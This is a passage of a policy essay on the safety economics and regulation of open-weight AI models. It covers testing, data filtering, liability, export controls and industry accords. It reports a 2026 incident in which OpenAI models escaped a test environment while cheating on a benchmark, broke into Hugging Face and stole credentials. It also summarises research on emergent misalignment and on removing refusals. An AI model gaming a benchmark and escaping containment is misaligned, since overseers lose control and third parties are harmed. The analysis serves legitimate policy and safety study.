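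CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 shows that testing only openly malicious requests can make a model's safeguards look better than they are. The model refused most of 30 such requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack but stated no harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison.

Nvidia and Alibaba have published more about everyday misuse. In 2024, Nvidia described testing Nemotron-4 340B with automated attacks, a set of questions about harmful content, and human testers. With Nemotron 3, it released about 11,000 labelled records of AI agents using tools, which developers can use to detect unsafe behaviour. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from September 2025, is a family of free models that classify requests and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. These tools help customers who choose to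 use them, but someone who wants to misuse a model won't install them.

Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 had no section on dangerous capabilities. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tested models including earlier versions of Qwen for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception. They found that no model crossed their "red lines".

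| Model | Risks in published tests | Testers | Results before the weights were public? | Abilities removed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Severe risks in Meta's framework | Meta | Main results on release day, full report promised | None announced |
| Nemotron | Mostly harmful content and known attacks | Nvidia | Described on release | None announced |
| Kimi K3 | Cyber | British and American governments | Yes, four days before the deadline | Weaker attack skills, probably by accident |
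| GLM-5.3 | Cyber and following instructions | Z.ai and its partners, then several outsiders | Only Z.ai's own | None announced |
| Qwen | Cyber, biology, deception and others | Two Chinese safety organisations | No | None announced |

OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For cyber risk, they trained it to solve hacking challenges. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. It might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models, but not substantially. This kind of test suits open-weight models because users can alter them after downloading them. It costs more than questioning the finished model, and OpenAI had a large paid business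 to protect if gpt-oss caused harm.

### Independent ratings

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and gave several companies that publish their models much lower grades.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Z.ai | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not rated | Not rated | D− |

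Publishing weights can't explain the whole difference. Elon Musk's xAI, which keeps its newest models closed, also got a D in December 2025. The institute gives credit for published policies, which may also put Chinese companies at a disadvantage if they follow government rules without publishing their own frameworks. It didn't rate Nvidia or Moonshot in these editions.

### Which protections survive a download?

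Users can switch off filters that run outside the model and train away its refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard tests as a lower limit on how easily people can misuse an open model. A model that was never trained on dangerous material is harder to misuse, because someone has to train it on that material first.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material through further training. These models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training. Filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

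Filtering the training documents used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. At that rate, it would have added at most $1.7 million to the $170 million computing cost of Llama 3.1-405B. The share should be smaller for a large model, because checking a document takes the same amount of computing whatever the size of the model being trained. Staff time and mistakes add to the cost, but computing costs alone don't explain why a company like Meta or Nvidia would skip filtering.

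The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was included in a prompt, so an AI agent that can search for documents might get around the protection. Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can remove specialised texts on dangerous viruses and keep most medical texts, but a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

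Modular training is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues reserved some parameters for biology. Training on text labelled as biology changed only those parameters, which the researchers later deleted. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an existing method for making a finished model forget. Modular training also worked better than filtering when documents were mislabelled.

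Modular training could appeal to a company that gives its models away because one training run might produce both a full model for approved customers and a safer one for the public. However, Shilov and colleagues worked with small models and ordinary biology text from Wikipedia, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a model the size of Kimi K3. Anthropic has since described its modular training research with the company AE Studio as promising for open-weight models.

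Supporters of these methods also call for other safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends tamper-resistant models and selective forgetting as a first line of defence, along with clear limits on what developers may release and better preparation across society for misuse.

### What outsiders can do with published weights

Published weights make some safety research much easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and tested its general abilities, cyber skills, safeguards and resistance to hijacking. Kimi K3's weights weren't yet public, and because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the British and American testers could run only a limited set of cyber tests on it.

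Small teams can do this work too. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with another company's service that ran the published weights without one. A tester with access only to Moonshot's service would have found it hard to tell the model's behaviour from the filter's.

Researchers can also change an open model to see how a problem develops. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen models on narrow kinds of bad advice, such as dangerous medical tips, and the models then gave harmful answers to up to 40% of unrelated questions. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough for many universities to study. Closed labs can use these findings because they also adapt models with further training.

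Published weights helped defenders in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that the models were trying to cheat on a benchmark. They got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of computers over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to study more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first sent the logs to closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The attack data and stolen credentials never left its systems.

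The breach is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. A closed lab could avoid such refusals by approving trusted defenders in advance, but the defenders would still have to send the lab their confidential data. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it readily worked with attack code, and it would have helped an attacker just as readily. Hugging Face, which has a business interest in open models, said the incident wasn't an argument against safeguards on closed ones. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

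The case also shows why it can be hard to hold a releasing firm responsible. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it, and OpenAI later identified the model as its own. If attackers run downloaded weights on private computers, there may be no company with records of what they did.

Defenders can use a model to find many software flaws before its weights are public. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects during their trials of GLM-5.3, including more than 1,000 of medium or high risk. Participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities using a closed model. Publishing the weights lets organisations that no lab has approved use the model for this work too, but attackers get it at the same time.

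### Who pays for safety work that everyone can use?

When one company that uses a free model pays to make it safer, the others benefit too, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay, as many did with OpenSSL, the free encryption software.

Governments and universities already do some of the safety work. American, British and Japanese public bodies have paid to test Chinese models, while the developers earn the income from them. Researchers at the University of Maryland built PropensityBench, a set of 5,874 scenarios that test whether a model chooses dangerous actions under pressure. Any developer can use it without paying to create its own. The university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes its use on Muse Spark. But testing only finds problems, and a government that tests a model after publication can't make the developer retrain it or recall the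 copies.

Rivals also pay for some testing. Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 gave the public useful information, but a company that sells models has more reason to look for faults in a competitor's free model than to fix them.

Companies that host free models could add filters and charge for them. In the earlier bug-fixing example, running the free model costs $0.50 per request, so a filter that costs $0.10 would raise the host's costs by 20%. Customers who didn't care about the filter could move to a cheaper host. Banks and hospitals might pay extra for it, but it wouldn't affect anyone running the model privately.

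Companies that earn money from open models could share the cost of making them safe. In July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies, calling for open research and for regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The members have a common interest in avoiding a disaster that turns governments against open weights, but also in persuading governments that the danger is small.

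Nvidia could do more than most companies that give models away because it publishes training data as well as weights. If it removed dangerous biological information from that data, developers who trained on it would get some of the protection without paying for the filtering. They could still add the information back, but they would have to find it elsewhere.

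## Which rules would change these incentives?

In July 2026, American technology companies disagreed publicly about how the government should treat open-weight models. Kimi K3 had just come out, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models.

### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published their letter supporting open weights. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Many of them gain when models are cheap. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Fireworks and Together AI charge customers to run open models. DoorDash, Uber and Spotify use AI in their own services. OpenAI and Google also signed, though they had more to lose because they sell closed models.

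The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let more people find and fix faults. They concede that a developer loses control of weights it has published and that modified copies are hard to trace. They want the government to provide computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

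Dario Amodei replied three days later on behalf of Anthropic, which hadn't signed. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American labs from competition, he acknowledged, but it wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He proposed three other measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
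- Crack down on distillation on an industrial scale.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

All three could help Anthropic, because the first two would hold back its Chinese competitors and the third could delay free models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Nvidia's position suits its own business just as well, because free models help it sell chips, and so would public spending on computing power.

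The signatories say defenders need models they can run themselves, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports them on cyberattacks. Amodei is more persuasive on biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to put in place. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weak here, because a programmer can often repair a software flaw within days.

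Amodei doesn't claim to know how the balance will turn out, and wants to settle the question by testing. His case for chip controls mainly concerns Chinese military power, which he says is a danger whether or not China publishes its models. The controls would affect free models only indirectly, by making them harder to train.

### Testing before release

A company that tests a model thoroughly risks losing customers to one that doesn't. If every company has to test, none can get ahead by skipping it. In Choi and colleagues' example, two firms with perfect tests both release early when the first to release keeps 90% of the market. Both would earn more if they waited, which a testing rule would make them do.

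Anthropic has backed a Massachusetts bill that requires independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and lets the state sue companies that don't comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. OpenAI backed a version without these requirements. Regular tests suit closed models because the developer can change or withdraw them. Once an open model is published, a test can only warn people, so open models should be tested before publication. Those tests should cover what happens when someone retrains the model to be dangerous, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

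The US government already tests some models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An order in June let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a process that may be classified. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs fear such rules will strengthen the largest companies. Secret thresholds make it harder for developers to keep a model just below them, but they may also leave a small lab unsure whether its next model is covered.

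Officials can also use safety reviews unpredictably. Five Democratic senators complained about the June order that took Fable 5 offline and about a request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for American Progress, a policy research group, wants to let companies challenge restrictions in court and let Congress overturn them. Without such limits, a government could favour some companies over others.

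Testing also costs small companies more relative to their revenue. If it cost $10 million, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of one quarter's revenue on it, while a startup with $50 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth of that. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, which would solve much of this problem. Foreign models are a harder problem. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to tests for biological risks because it is in danger too. If only American developers had to test, they would release models later, and customers might use Chinese ones in the meantime.

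### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that the promises will later become law.

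The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord treats Meta and Nvidia, which publish many of their models, the same as companies that mainly sell access. But internal controls protect the public less once a model can be downloaded. An auditor could check whether Meta tested a model properly before publishing it, but not what people did with their copies. Moonshot and Z.ai, whose free models put the most pressure on American labs, didn't sign.

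A company that broke its promises under the accord would risk its reputation and its relations with the government, but would not face a fine. The accord also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

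The EU's AI Act gives developers a small reason to publish their models. Those who release a genuinely open-source general-purpose model don't have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Constantin explains that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. Meta passed that level in 2024 with Llama 3.1-405B. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The exemption is therefore unlikely to help the free models that compete most strongly with the leading labs.

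A developer that charges for its model also loses the exemption, according to *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025). This favours companies that earn their money elsewhere. A small Nemotron model could qualify, but a small model probably couldn't if its developer demanded a share of hosts' revenue.

Qiu and colleagues also study how a developer responds to a legal definition of open source. In their theory, the developer chooses a level of openness from zero to one. At zero, it doesn't release the model. Just above zero, it offers a closed model, and at one, it publishes every component without restrictions on use. If it chooses a level below the legal threshold, it pays a penalty, which can represent the cost of duties that open models escape. Another company then adapts the model for a particular use. Openness makes this cheaper,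 but the developer gives up income from selling access and gains only a better reputation.

The developer meets the threshold only if

p ≥ θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

where:

- p is the penalty.
- θ is the threshold.
- δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model.
- ε is the reputational gain from full openness.
- c is the cost of running the model.
- α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after adaptation.

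The table applies the theory to a developer that keeps all the revenue from a closed model, with a reputational gain of 0.15, a running cost of 0.01 and an initial performance of 1.

| Penalty as a share of the closed model's revenue | Threshold of 0.3 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Stays closed | Stays closed | Stays closed |
| 70% | Opens to 0.3 | Stays closed | Stays closed |
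| 110% | Opens to 0.3 | Opens to 0.5 | Doesn't release the model |

If the penalty for falling short of a required level of openness is high enough, the developer opens its model exactly as far as the law requires. If the penalty is too low, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, so the rule adds costs without making the model more open. If both the penalty and the required level of openness are very high, the developer doesn't release the model at all.

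The effect of an openness rule also depends on the model's quality. A weak model earns little when closed, so the rule can benefit both the developer and the company that adapts the model by encouraging the adapter to improve it. With a strong model, the rule can at best move income from the developer to the adapter. The theory also predicts that, even without regulation, developers will keep their best models closed and open some weaker ones, as Google does.

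The penalties in the table are probably too high, because Qiu and colleagues assume that fully opening a model is expensive. In the example it costs as much as the closed model would earn, but uploading weights is cheap. Even if opening a model were free, a successful lab would lose far more in sales than it could save on paperwork, so Anthropic is unlikely to publish Claude because of the EU exemption. A chip company that expects a release to increase its sales would need a much smaller incentive.

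The definition of open source could have a larger effect on companies that already want to publish. If releasing downloadable weights is enough to qualify, many will release nothing more. Under Singapore's framework, which Qiu and colleagues cite, open-source developers are expected to provide all the code, documentation and data others would need to retrain the model. Such a rule would help outside researchers, but it would also help competitors, and a requirement of full openness can backfire through the openness trap. Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks and competition between several developers, so a government can't use their theory to decide how much openness to require.

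### Liability for companies that publish models

Making a company liable for misuse of its free model would give it a stronger financial reason to prevent that misuse. In the earlier example, a protection costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, so the company breaks even on it if it bears 20% of that harm. If attackers can remove the protection and it prevents only $15 million of harm, the company would have to bear 67% of that amount to break even.

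Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care, while under a fault-based rule it pays only if it didn't. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that China's Supreme People's Court has chosen a fault-based approach for generative AI software. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care developers and providers have compared with users.

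A fault-based liability rule lets a careful company release a model without risking ruinous damages. But courts have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and they have little experience doing this for open models. Mandatory tests could set a minimum standard, although some companies would do no more than the minimum.

Liability also depends on finding the model's developer, which can be hard, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Closed labs keep records of what their customers do, so the same rule could burden them more than it burdens companies that publish weights.

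Some developers also couldn't pay for a disaster. A $1 billion judgment would already bankrupt a company as small as Z.ai, so the threat of a $10 billion one wouldn't make it more careful. Governments could require insurance, and insurers would then charge careless developers more. But insurers have few past cases to help them set a fair price. Strict liability could also frighten universities and startups into keeping harmless models private, leaving most releases to companies as rich as Nvidia and Meta.

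### Limits on distillation

Limiting distillation would protect model sellers' profits by giving them a longer lead. In the earlier example, preventing distillation delays free models by five months, and the lab's extra profit from releasing immediately rises from $200 million to $450 million.

The lab could spend the extra money on safety work, but it would also be less willing to hold the model back, because it would now lose sales by waiting. A longer lead would make each new model more profitable and so give labs more reason to race. However, the public would have up to five more months to prepare before a dangerous capability became freely available.

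The two sides of the July dispute are fairly close on unlawful copying. Both support targeted legal and commercial measures against it. The signatories want to protect ordinary distillation, which many developers use to improve their models, while Amodei objects to industrial-scale operations. American officials have accused Chinese labs of such copying, and Axios reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his agency regards it as theft of intellectual property. Supporters of open models fear that this approach would also restrict models developed without distillation.

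Copying is hard to prove from a finished model, since AI-written text is now all over the web. Labs can watch for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, but a determined copier can spread the questions over many accounts. A ban would be hardest to enforce against developers in countries whose governments don't cooperate.

### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict how its companies publish models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters. They asked for comments by 15 November. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that one reason the commerce ministry gave was the risk of misuse, such as AI that writes malicious code.

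The draft would completely ban some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Copies of Kimi K3 could therefore keep circulating, though they would do so even without the exemption.

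China could place more export controls on new AI models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover running restricted models overseas but not giving foreign customers online access to them. A Chinese lab could therefore sell access from its own servers without a licence, but might need one before an American company could host the same model. If officials were slow to approve licences, Chinese labs would have more reason to keep their best models closed. American labs would benefit because free equivalents would take longer to appear.

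So far, China doesn't seem to be trying to stop open releases. On 22 October, only six days after the draft came out, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for publishing models and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If approvals stay that easy, the controls will change little for most labs, but they give the government a way to hold back a particular model.

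### Public money for safety work

Public funding could support safety work that helps everyone but doesn't earn any one company enough to pay for it. Examples include shared tests, tools for filtering dangerous material from training data, and research on safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. Some of this work, such as filtering, is fairly cheap. Public funding could continue even if free models cut the labs' profits.

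The July letter's request for public investment in testing tools fits this purpose. Its request for more computing power for startups and researchers is less clearly about safety, since many of them would use it to build more capable models. Much of the money for computing power would probably go to signatories such as Nvidia and Amazon.

Public grants could also replace money that companies would have spent anyway. If Meta planned to spend $10 million on testing and the government paid for it instead, Meta would save $10 million and its model would be no safer. Paying independent testers for additional work would partly avoid this problem, but the testers would need access to open models before release.

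### A common limit on speed

A common limit on development speed would reduce the advantage of rushing, and Gan's theory predicts that labs under such a rule would move far more slowly than labs that race. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a limit. Willison lists Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

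The limit would have to cover companies that publish models as well as those that sell access. If it applied only to closed labs, free models would keep improving and reduce what those labs could charge, as in the earlier bug-fixing example. The labs would have a strong reason to lobby against the limit or look for ways around it.

A limit on large training runs could reduce Nvidia's chip sales, while Meta, which buys chips, might save money. Governments could probably enforce this limit more easily than one on releases, because large runs need thousands of chips in places that inspectors can visit. But people could still improve published models using less computing power, which inspectors might miss.

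A limit could also protect the companies that are ahead, since newcomers would need special permission to catch up. If the companies agreed on the limit among themselves, they might break competition law unless the government approved. If chip makers kept expanding production while it was in force, labs could speed up very quickly once it ended.
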